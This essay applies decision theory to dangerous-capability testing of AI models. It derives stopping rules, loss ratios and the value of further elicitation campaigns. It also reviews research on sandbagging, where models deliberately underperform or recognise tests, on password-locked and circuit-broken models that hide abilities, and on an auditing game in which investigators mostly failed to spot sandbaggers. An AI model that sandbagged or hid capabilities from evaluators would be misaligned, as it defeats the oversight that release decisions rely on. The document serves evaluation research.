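# How much testing is enough? Weighing the cost of eliciting AI capabilities against the loss from missing a dangerous one

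## The decision to stop looking for a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a novice develop a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside firms run some too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results.

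Many companies use tests to decide whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets such thresholds in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the thresholds may change.) That same month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after testing, the company still could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI kept testing, but it also tightened security at once and paused internal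 work on Astra that did not meet the new controls.

A model's answer to a plain question is a poor guide to what it can do. Capability elicitation means getting a model to show its abilities through better prompts, tools, more computing power, fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) or scaffolding (software that leads the model through a task in repeated steps). In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, also lists generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and finds that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a competent team can still miss a capability. Hidden headroom is the gap between what testing has shown a model can do and what it could do with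 better elicitation.

### What a failed attempt establishes

When a model completes a task in testing, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but they learn much less when it fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but, under current methods, not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. It gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one benchmark, and 71% after a different team built new scaffolding around it.

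Two years later the position is much the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, since testers with limited access or resources often miss faults. They add that models have distinguished tests from real use more often since 2024, and that in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

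According to Barnett and Thiergart, when the concern is misuse by people, evaluators don't need to find everything the model could do, as long as they are better at elicitation than anyone who might attack with it. A strong team with privileged access could in principle meet that standard, but Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations do not. The team would also lose its advantage if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaked or the developer published them. When the concern is a model acting on aims of its own, even that standard is too weak, because the model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

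All of this shows that a hidden capability is possible but not how probable it is, and an evaluator with a release date needs at least a rough idea of that probability. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, is one way to set out the problem.

### Four losses

Here, an elicitation campaign is one complete, independently run attempt to elicit a given capability, and a null result is a campaign that ends without finding it. After a null result, the model may or may not have the capability, in the sense that somebody (or the model itself) could bring it out after release. The evaluator can make a final decision by releasing the model without special safeguards or by choosing the fallback, which is to withhold the model, or treat it as dangerous and add safeguards, without waiting for proof. The evaluator can also postpone the decision and run another campaign.

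Two states and two final actions give four outcomes, each with a loss. The table lists these losses for an example evaluation, using illustrative figures.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 1,000 (a missed capability) | 0 |
| **Fallback** | 0 | 10 (needless caution) |

One further campaign costs 1, in the same unit. Using the same unit for both quantities matters more than which unit it is. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), a paper on when to stop reading through a pile of documents, gives an example in which an analyst's time costs £5 per document and a relevant document saves £200 in litigation. The two can be compared because both are in pounds. Without a common scale, according to the paper, no principled stopping rule exists. The conversion is much harder for AI models, since it may require weighing deaths against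 a few weeks of sales.

The table has two zeros because each column measures loss relative to the best action available in that state. A developer that withholds a dangerous model still gives up revenue, but the table does not count this as a loss because withholding was the right decision. The zero for the fallback on a dangerous model also assumes that the fallback prevents all the harm, which is optimistic. Thieves can still take a withheld model's weights, and people can bypass safeguards on a released one. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a competition that identified more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. If safeguards stopped only nine-tenths of the harm, this zero would become 100.

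Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's measures on Astra follow the same logic.

### What one null result changes

The evaluator next needs a prior, which is the probability, estimated before the next campaign, that the model has a hidden dangerous capability. In the example evaluation it is 0.02. The expected loss of an action is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for release and 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 for the fallback. An evaluator who had to decide at this point should choose the fallback, even though the model is 98% likely to be harmless.

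Suppose that the evaluator runs one campaign instead. Its detection probability, the chance that it finds the capability if the model has it, is 0.8 in the example, and it never raises a false alarm. Picture 10,000 models that look like this one from the outside. Of these, 200 have the capability. The campaign finds it in 160 of them and misses it in 40. The other 9,800 models also produce a null result, because they have nothing to find. A null result therefore puts the model in a group of 9,840, of which 40 are dangerous, and 40 divided by 9,840 is about 0.004. This revised figure is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line, with p for the prior and d for the detection probability:

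posterior = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)] = 0.004 / 0.984 ≈ 0.004

The expected loss of release is now about 4.1 and that of the fallback just under 10, so release has become the better action. The choice changes at the probability where the two expected losses are equal. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), a paper about approving production processes, gives a general formula for this threshold. Under its rule, a process is approved if its probability of failure is no higher than the loss from a false rejection divided by the sum of the losses from false rejection and false acceptance. With the illustrative losses, the threshold is 10 / 1,010, or just under 0.01, so the probability has fallen from above the threshold (the prior of 0.02) to below it (the posterior of 0.004). The threshold depends on the loss ratio, which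 is the loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards divided by the loss from needlessly using the fallback on a harmless one. Here the ratio is 100. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, bases a release rule for AI models on a ratio of the same kind.

The conclusion depends heavily on the detection probability. If the campaign had only a 0.3 chance of finding the capability, the same null result would lower the probability that the capability exists to 0.014, and the fallback would remain the better choice. With this prior and these losses, a single null result justifies release only if the detection probability exceeds 0.51. It is probably most useful to read Barnett and Thiergart's objection as a point about this detection probability. A null result from a campaign that would very likely have found the capability is real evidence that the capability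 is absent, even though tests establish only lower bounds on what a model can do. But if nobody can tell how good the elicitation was, nobody can justify the estimate of 0.8 either. A model that recognises tests and underperforms in them lowers the detection probability of every campaign it recognises, and repeating such campaigns does not give independent chances of success.

The evaluator decides separately whether to pay for another testing campaign, by comparing its price with the expected value of sample information (EVSI). EVSI is how much the expected loss falls, on average, if the evaluator runs a particular imperfect test before deciding.

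### Why the two errors are unequal

Missing a dangerous capability can do far more damage than a needless fallback, partly because the harm itself can be very large and partly because the error is harder to undo. A company that has withheld a harmless model can release it next month, but it cannot recall the weights of a dangerous one after publishing them. If the company provides access only through its own servers, it has more room to correct the error, though it can prevent only harm that has not yet happened.

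Needless caution still has drawbacks. People who would have used the model have to go without it. OpenAI argues, for instance, that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do, and defenders cannot use a model that has not been released. The company also loses revenue, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Evaluators and security engineers who spend weeks on a harmless model also have less time for the next one, which may be dangerous.

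OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that caution has a cost, but not how large it is. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that the company had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because of unauthorised behaviour rather than a suspected hidden capability, but a delay costs the same whatever the reason. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and accepts this in exchange for greater confidence.

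If the loss from needless caution were zero instead of the 10 in the table, the turning point in the example would also fall to zero. Any remaining doubt would then be enough to forbid release, and no evaluator would have a reason to pay for a test, since the fallback would always be safe and cause no loss.

### Two questions

No developer appears to have published a full calculation of this kind, with a prior, a detection probability, the two losses and the cost of another campaign, though some may do one privately. Companies do publish thresholds and conditional promises. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) observed that these promises often lacked extensive justification. He still defended them as first versions that companies could try out and improve, arguing that mature risk management could take decades to develop.

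The improvement since then has not extended to weighing the cost of more testing against the loss from missing a dangerous capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues find that AI companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through policies and practices, and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that structured methods of risk analysis, common in nuclear safety and flight control, are not yet in wide use for AI. OpenAI has begun to write guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company still calls them an "aspirational north star". Even a finished safety case need not include a comparison between the cost of one more test and what that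 test might reveal.

One question in this calculation is how much unequal stakes should increase testing. Doubling the loss ratio roughly halves the probability at which release becomes acceptable, but it doesn't necessarily mean the evaluator should test twice as much. The right amount of testing depends on what each further campaign can find, and on whether the fallback sacrifices so little that testing is pointless.

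The other question is where the numbers could come from. The 0.02 and 0.8 in the example are invented, and different values could reverse the decision. People in other fields have long had to estimate such numbers or manage without them. Those searching for a lost submarine had to estimate how likely it was to be in an area of seabed they had already searched. British judges had to decide how far the cost of a safety measure in a coal mine had to exceed its benefit before the owner was allowed to refuse it.

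## How much a clean red-team result proves: a loss-ratio rule from 2026

In the example evaluation, a single null result justified release only because the campaign was assumed to have a 0.8 chance of finding the capability. In a preprint posted in July 2026, before peer review, Kaur, who works for the company APIsec Research Labs, works out more generally how much a null result proves and how much proof a release decision needs. She studies red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to draw harmful output from a model. She does not claim that the mathematics is new. Her argument rests mainly on a 1983 result by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on how to interpret medical studies in which nothing went wrong, which she applies to the design of AI tests.

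### From the loss ratio to a number of trials

The rule uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds that a model is dangerous are the probability that it is dangerous divided by the probability that it is acceptable, so a prior of 0.02 means odds of 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49. Releasing the model is the better choice when

P(dangerous) × loss from a wrong release ≤ P(acceptable) × loss from a needless fallback

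Dividing both sides by P(acceptable) and by the loss from a wrong release leaves the odds on the left and 1/L on the right, where L is the loss ratio. With a loss ratio of 100, the evaluator should release once the odds fall to 1 to 100. These odds equal a probability of just under 0.01, the threshold in the example evaluation.

A test result changes the odds by multiplication. The likelihood ratio of a null result is the chance of getting it from a dangerous model, divided by the chance of getting it from an acceptable one. The posterior odds are the prior odds times this ratio, so the null result justifies release if

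likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

A smaller ratio is stronger evidence of safety. In the example evaluation, the right-hand side is 1 / (100 × 1/49), or 0.49. A campaign with a detection probability of 0.8 and no false alarms has a ratio of 0.2, well below that. An evaluator who thought the model as likely as not to be dangerous would need a ratio of 0.01 or lower, which takes three independent null results (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

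Kaur first applies the rule to benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts. Each prompt is a trial, and the harm rate is the share of prompts that produce harmful output. She compares a dangerous model with an acceptable one that has half its harm rate, because a reduction of one half is what safety reports most commonly claim. If the dangerous model's harm rate is h, then n trials without any harmful output have a likelihood ratio of

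[(1 − h) / (1 − h/2)]ⁿ

At a harm rate of 1 in 100, each clean trial multiplies the odds by about 0.995, so the evidence accumulates slowly. The table shows how many clean trials the rule requires at a loss ratio of 100. The column for even prior odds gives Kaur's figures, and the last column applies her formula to the illustrative prior from the example evaluation.

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean trials needed, even prior odds | Clean trials needed, prior of 0.02 |
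|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 142 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 1,426 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 14,266 |

The prior matters a good deal, and Kaur's rule does not supply one. The comparison model matters too, because roughly half as many trials would be enough if an acceptable model never produced the harmful output.

Under this formula, the amount of testing required depends much more on how rare the harm is than on how large the loss would be. The number of trials grows with the logarithm of the loss ratio. At a harm rate of 1 in 100 and even odds, raising the loss ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the requirement, from 915 trials to 1,829. Making the harm a hundred times rarer multiplies the requirement by a hundred.

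### When the harm is too rare for a benchmark

Kaur also runs the calculation backwards. If an evaluator can afford at most N trials, the lowest harm rate at which a clean benchmark can provide enough evidence is approximately

2 × ln(1 / required likelihood ratio) / N

(The 2 comes from the assumption that the acceptable model has half the harm rate.) With 100,000 trials, this minimum is about 1.4 in 100,000 if the aim is only to halve the odds, and about 9 in 100,000 for the hundredfold reduction in the table. If the harm rate is below 9 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would leave the odds too high for release. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has good measurements of the rates. Where a harm might be that rare, she thinks evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds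 of evidence.

Existing benchmarks are much smaller than 100,000 prompts. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100, and AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59% of the time. For more common harms, though, she defends benchmarks against their critics. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would get a clean result on AdvBench only 0.5% of the time, and such a result cuts the odds of danger about fourteenfold.

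The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a developer that generates prompts automatically could probably exceed it. But prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of prompts overstates the evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, 520 prompts, with 25 to a template and a modest correlation between them, provide only as much evidence as about 153 independent ones. A clean run also provides no evidence about prompts unlike those tested. Kaur found that the prompts in two public benchmarks differed measurably from a sample of ordinary user queries, although she had no collection of real attacks to compare them with.

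### Why a high success rate is not enough

A harm rate per prompt is a natural measure for a model that occasionally misbehaves. It fits a hidden capability less well, because plain prompts might never draw the capability out, however many are tried. Kaur therefore restates the rule for any elicitation procedure, including campaigns by skilled people who adapt their approach as they go. The restated rule depends on two probabilities. The detection probability is the chance that the procedure draws out the harm if the model is dangerous. The false-alarm rate is the chance that it appears to do so if the model is acceptable, and is zero in the example evaluation.

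Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Given 1,000 models of each kind, it would fail against 100 dangerous models and 900 acceptable ones, so a null result lowers the odds that a model is dangerous from even to 1 to 9. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, it would fail against 100 dangerous models and 150 acceptable ones, and a null result would lower the odds only to 2 to 3. The success rate against dangerous models is the same in both cases, but a null result from the second campaign is weak evidence that a model is acceptable because the campaign succeeds against most acceptable models too.

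Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. A null result from the campaign with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 carries 3.17 bits. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, five null results together carry only 2.92 bits, and if the two rates were equal, a null result would carry no evidence. A plain benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide 3.17 bits at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The hundredfold reduction would take 9,204 clean prompts at that harm rate, but only three null results from campaigns with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, or twelve from campaigns with rates of 0.9 and 0.85. Kaur makes clear that these rates are illustrative and were not measured on any real procedure, but they show why an evaluator should usually try to improve the method before adding more prompts.

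The rule depends on counting trials correctly. An expert who sends a model a hundred probes, choosing each one in light of the previous answer, has run one trial. If the expert starts with a mistaken idea of how to get the model to cooperate, many of the later probes will share the mistake, so their failures are not a hundred separate pieces of evidence. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. Even then, two teams with similar methods may miss a capability for the same reason. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting each probe as a trial.

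The same problem can affect a benchmark. If a model recognises the test and underperforms throughout, ten thousand prompts may provide little more evidence than one. Published results can also be unclear about what they count. In 2023, Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts, sampling five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that readers cannot tell from this what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, although responses are what users receive.

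### Experiments with planted abilities

To estimate a detection probability, an evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the capability. The evaluator runs the elicitation procedure on this model and sees how often it succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. In the closest published studies, researchers hide an ability in a model and then test whether elicitation can recover it.

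In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform a task well only if the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the results with the models' performance with the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

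Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model did better than the weaker one but often fell far short of its real ability. They note that this result weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers without showing it any. This recovered most of the ability in programming if the model's initial visible answers were good enough. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very poor performer and rarely found a correct answer to reinforce. An evaluator looking for an ability beyond that of human experts could lack good demonstrations and also have few correct answers to reward.

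In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) added circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the internal activity behind a behaviour, to make a planted ability harder to reach. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model resisted prompting on programming tasks but not fine-tuning. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later tried several methods on models of both types. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.) They report these percentage accuracies for one pair of models:

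| Elicitation method | Password-locked model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 26.8 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 60.8 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 58.4 |
| The method the paper proposes | 52.3 | 57.1 |

Niyigaba and colleagues were promoting their own method, so their comparison of it with rival methods calls for some caution. But the best method clearly depended on how the ability had been hidden. Worked examples did well on the password-locked model and poorly on the circuit-broken one, while fine-tuning did the reverse. Results from fine-tuning the password-locked model also had a spread of about 17 points around the average over five runs, so an evaluator who fine-tuned it only once might have recovered much of the hidden ability or almost none.

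All these experimenters knew that there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues from the AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested a team that did not know this. One group prepared five models, two sandbagging and three benign, and gave some of the benign ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second group had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, and classified only one of the five correctly. It was confident that only one model was fit to deploy, and that model was a sandbagger. After another 80 hours, with permission to fine-tune, the group classified two correctly.

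Finding the ability was easier than recognising that a model had been hiding it. Taylor and colleagues report that fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The investigators ran out of time to try this on the task where one of the models was underperforming, but the researchers showed after the game that it worked there too. Fine-tuning that model on other tasks had no effect, because it was sandbagging on only one. The need for a correct demonstration of the task itself is a serious limitation for dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator may not have one.

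The same fine-tuning also raised the scores of some benign models, in one case by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. This is a false alarm for someone trying to catch sandbaggers, but it may not be for someone deciding on release, since an attacker able to fine-tune the model could obtain the same improvement. A clearer false alarm occurred in noughts and crosses. One demonstration brought most of the models close to a perfect score, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had been shown. The training had taught the models an answer, so the score was little evidence of what they could already do. Evaluators who fine-tune a model need to know how often this happens, because it is part of the false-alarm rate in Kaur's formula.

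Finke and colleagues show how much the choice of positive control can matter. They took models that look for security flaws in code and trained them to report easy flaws but withhold harder ones. They then tried the same seven elicitation methods on several of these models. The original model, before this training, reported 71% of the hard flaws when asked. A password-locked version reported under 1% when asked plainly, but up to 61% under the most effective method. A version trained to resist elicitation never reported more than 8%. The much weaker model that stood in for a human overseer could find about 8% without help, so on this measure the resistant model looked no more capable than its overseer.

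In the standard test, one method trained the resistant model on unrelated conversations for 64 steps, and the model kept withholding. After 512 steps it stopped withholding and reported 40% of the hard flaws, but still more training made its answers incoherent. The null result at 64 steps was therefore partly due to too little training, and an evaluator who stopped there would have had no obvious sign that eight times as much would change the result.

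These figures measure how much performance comes back on a particular model, not how often a whole campaign succeeds, so none of them is a detection probability. To estimate one, an evaluator would have to decide how much recovered performance counts as a discovery, then repeat the campaign on many different models. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of investigators, and they decline to estimate a rate from such a small sample.

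If an evaluator nonetheless used Finke and colleagues' percentages in the example evaluation, the decision would depend on the reference model. With a detection probability of 0.61, a null result lowers the probability of a hidden capability from 0.02 to about 0.008, and release is the better choice. With a detection probability of 0.08, a null result lowers that probability only to about 0.018, and the evaluator should use the fallback.

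### Whether planted abilities resemble hidden ones

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a naturally hidden ability might be harder to recover than the ones they hid. A password-locked model follows a simple rule about when to perform well, while a real model's behaviour might depend on its circumstances in more complicated ways. The researchers also trained the original model to be good at the task before they locked it, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. And although the locked model's answers were poor, it had at least learned to attempt the task, so reinforcement learning had attempts to improve on.

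Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so an ability hidden by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to bring back. To test this worry, the researchers trained small models from scratch to hide an ability and compared them with models that had learned to hide it later. Unlocking the models trained from scratch took two to four times as many demonstrations, though the number was still small. This is somewhat reassuring, but the task was an artificial one with sequences of digits, and the models were thousands of times smaller than those developers now release.

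Taylor and colleagues think that a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own might adapt to the evaluator's methods, which would make it harder to elicit than a password-locked one. But it might also have to reason about when to underperform, and investigators could notice that reasoning. The models in their experiment had learned to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it.

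Evaluators often underestimate a model even when it isn't hiding anything. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, became much better at exploiting memory flaws when it was given new scaffolding. Greenblatt and colleagues say that password-locked models test whether evaluators can recover an ability that some prompt would reveal, and that they may be a poor guide to what a model could do with better tools or further training. A high recovery rate in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that evaluators have avoided the most common error, which is to test a model without the tools or training that would improve it.

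Researchers could make the controls more natural. Finke and colleagues mention a proposal by Casademunt and colleagues (2026) to use models that censor certain subjects, since these models withhold real knowledge that nobody had to plant. For now, it seems safest to treat a recovery rate from a planted ability as an optimistic estimate of the detection probability, and to try the campaign on several reference models that hide the ability in different ways. The case for release is weak if an evaluator can justify it only with the rate from the easiest of these models.

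### What the rule leaves out

Even if the detection probability were measured perfectly, Kaur's rule would determine only how much evidence is enough for release. It doesn't include the cost of a trial, so it requires 92,097 clean prompts whether a computer can run and grade them overnight or an expert has to read every answer. In the example evaluation, the rule requires one null result before release whether the campaign costs 1 or 50. If it costs 50, the evaluator would do better to use the fallback immediately, because the fallback's expected loss is only 9.8.

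## What one more elicitation campaign is worth

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out how to include the cost of collecting evidence, which Kaur's rule omits. They wrote for decision-makers who could take a sample before choosing, such as a manager deciding whether to accept a batch of parts with an unknown share of defects. Ronald Howard developed the same idea in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. The method estimates what information is worth before anyone collects it, so that the decision-maker can compare this value with the cost of collecting it.

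The calculation needs five quantities, shown here with the example evaluation's illustrative values: the prior p (0.02), the loss M from a missed capability (1,000), the loss F from a needless fallback (10), the detection probability d (0.8) and the cost c of a campaign (1).

### The most that any test can be worth

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much the expected loss would fall if the evaluator learned the truth before deciding:

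EVPI = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss if the truth is known first

An evaluator who knew the truth would use the fallback on a dangerous model and release a harmless one. Both outcomes have a loss of zero in the example, so the second term disappears and the EVPI is simply the expected loss of the better action:

EVPI = the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F

Release has an expected loss of 20 and the fallback has an expected loss of 9.8, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 9.8. A real test can miss things, so it cannot be worth more than that.

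The formula also shows that the EVPI can never exceed the expected cost of the fallback, (1 − p)F. However bad a missed capability would be, the evaluator can always avoid that loss by using the fallback, so perfect information can save at most the fallback's expected cost. If M rose from 1,000 to a billion, release would look far worse, but the EVPI would still be 9.8.

The ceiling stays the same even if the fallback is imperfect. If safeguards stopped only nine-tenths of the harm, the expected loss of the fallback would rise by 2, to 11.8. Knowing the truth would not improve the safeguards, so that extra loss of 2 would remain and the EVPI would still be 9.8.

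This ceiling applies to one release decision in which the evaluator learns only whether the capability is present. If a campaign finds a capability, engineers may also learn how to block it, and evaluators may be able to reuse the campaign's methods on the next model. An evaluator who expects these benefits should add them to the value of the campaign.

### The example evaluation in full

For an imperfect test, the evaluator has to consider each possible result, work out the best action after it, and average the expected losses. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is

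EVSI = expected loss of the best action now − average, over the possible results, of the expected loss of the best action after each result

In the example, one campaign finds the capability with probability 0.016 (0.02 × 0.8), and the evaluator then uses the fallback and loses nothing. With probability 0.984 it ends in a null result, and the better action is then release, with an expected loss of about 4.07. The expected loss with the campaign is 0.016 × 0 + 0.984 × 4.07, or 4.0. Without the campaign it is 9.8, so the campaign is worth 9.8 − 4.0 = 5.8.

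All of this value comes from the null result. Without the test, the evaluator would choose the fallback, and finding the capability would only confirm that choice. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's formulas, a result that leaves the original choice unchanged has zero value, even if it makes the decision-maker far more confident. So a test has value only if at least one possible result would change the choice.

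The same method gives the value of a longer plan. The evaluator stops as soon as a campaign finds the capability, and releases the model if all n planned campaigns end in null results. Before the first campaign, the expected loss from release is pM(1 − d)ⁿ, or 20 × 0.2ⁿ here.

| Campaigns planned | Expected loss from the decision | Value added by the last campaign | Expected cost of testing | Total |
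|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | – | 0 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.98 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2.96 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 3.94 | 3.98 |

(The cost of two campaigns is slightly less than 2 because the evaluator skips the second if the first finds the capability.)

Two campaigns give the lowest total of testing cost and expected loss. A third would cost about 1 and reduce the expected loss by only 0.64, so the evaluator should release the model after two null results. By then, the probability of a hidden capability is about 0.0008 and the expected loss from release is 0.82. Even a perfect third test could reduce that loss by at most 0.82, which is less than the test would cost.

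Real testing often has a set-up cost as well, such as building a secure environment or training a specialist team. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that a fixed cost does not change the best number of observations if any are made, but it can make testing not worth doing at all. In the example, two campaigns leave the evaluator about 7 better off than using the fallback immediately. The evaluator should therefore still run two campaigns if the set-up cost is 6, but none if it is 8.

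### Why the first campaign can be worth nothing

The table suggests a simple stopping rule, which is to run another campaign whenever its EVSI is greater than its cost. This rule gives the right answer in the example but can fail badly when the stakes are higher.

Suppose a missed capability would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, and nothing else changes. The evaluator should now release the model only if the probability of a hidden capability is below about 0.001. One null result lowers that probability from 0.02 to 0.004, which is still too high, so the evaluator would use the fallback whatever the campaign finds. Because the campaign cannot change the action, its EVSI is zero, and an evaluator who follows the simple rule never starts testing.

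Yet testing is well worth it:

| Campaigns planned | Expected loss from the decision | Value of all the campaigns together | Expected cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | – | 0 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 10.80 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 9.98 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 2.96 | 4.56 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 9.5 | 3.94 | 4.26 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 9.7 | 4.92 | 4.99 |

The best plan is to run four campaigns, which gives a total of 4.26, compared with 9.8 for taking the fallback immediately. The first campaign is useful only as a step towards the later ones, because it takes two null results to make release the better action. Under the simple rule, the first campaign has no value because the evaluator is assumed to decide straight after it.

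The remedy is to compare whole plans. Looking two campaigns ahead would not have been enough here, since two together are worth 1.8 and cost 1.98. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that it is never worth spending more on sampling than the expected loss of deciding immediately, which is 9.8. Ten campaigns would have an expected cost just above that, so the evaluator only has to compare plans of nine campaigns or fewer.

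An evaluator can often avoid the longer calculation. If one more campaign is worth more than it costs, the evaluator should run it. If even perfect information would be worth less than a campaign costs, the evaluator should stop testing. The longer calculation matters only when the cost falls between the value of one campaign (EVSI) and the value of perfect information (EVPI). The evaluator with 10,000 at stake starts in that range, with an EVSI of 0 and an EVPI of 9.8. After one null result, the next campaign by itself is worth 1.8, which is more than it costs, so the evaluator can decide to run it without the longer calculation.

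The rule can also fail at the original stakes if the campaigns are weak. With a detection probability of 0.3, the first two campaigns together are worth nothing, and three cost slightly more than they are worth. The best plan is to run six, but its total of 8.3 is only modestly better than 9.8.

Hwang and Won (2026) acknowledge the same weakness in a similar rule in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*. Their simulated machine controller could spend resources on diagnostic tests before choosing how to carry out a task. It valued one test at a time, but several tests can be useful together even when none of them passes the one-step comparison.

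Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the general problem in a 1984 paper. According to *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, they showed in a seemingly general model that a small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Free information never makes a decision-maker worse off, so if a larger amount is useful, the value of information must rise at an increasing rate at some point. Economists call this a non-concavity. In the original example, returns diminish from the start (5.8, 3.2, 0.64 and 0.13), so the value follows a concave curve. With 10,000 at stake, successive campaigns add 0, 1.8, 6.4, 1.3 and 0.3, so returns increase before they diminish.

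Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, noted that the original result assumed a finite number of possible states and test results, and gave conditions for it that do not need this assumption. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* adds that the value of information can start to rise faster at several points, wherever the decision-maker would switch to a different action. An evaluator who can choose among several levels of safeguards, rather than only release or the fallback, could therefore find more than one stretch of testing where a single campaign looks pointless.

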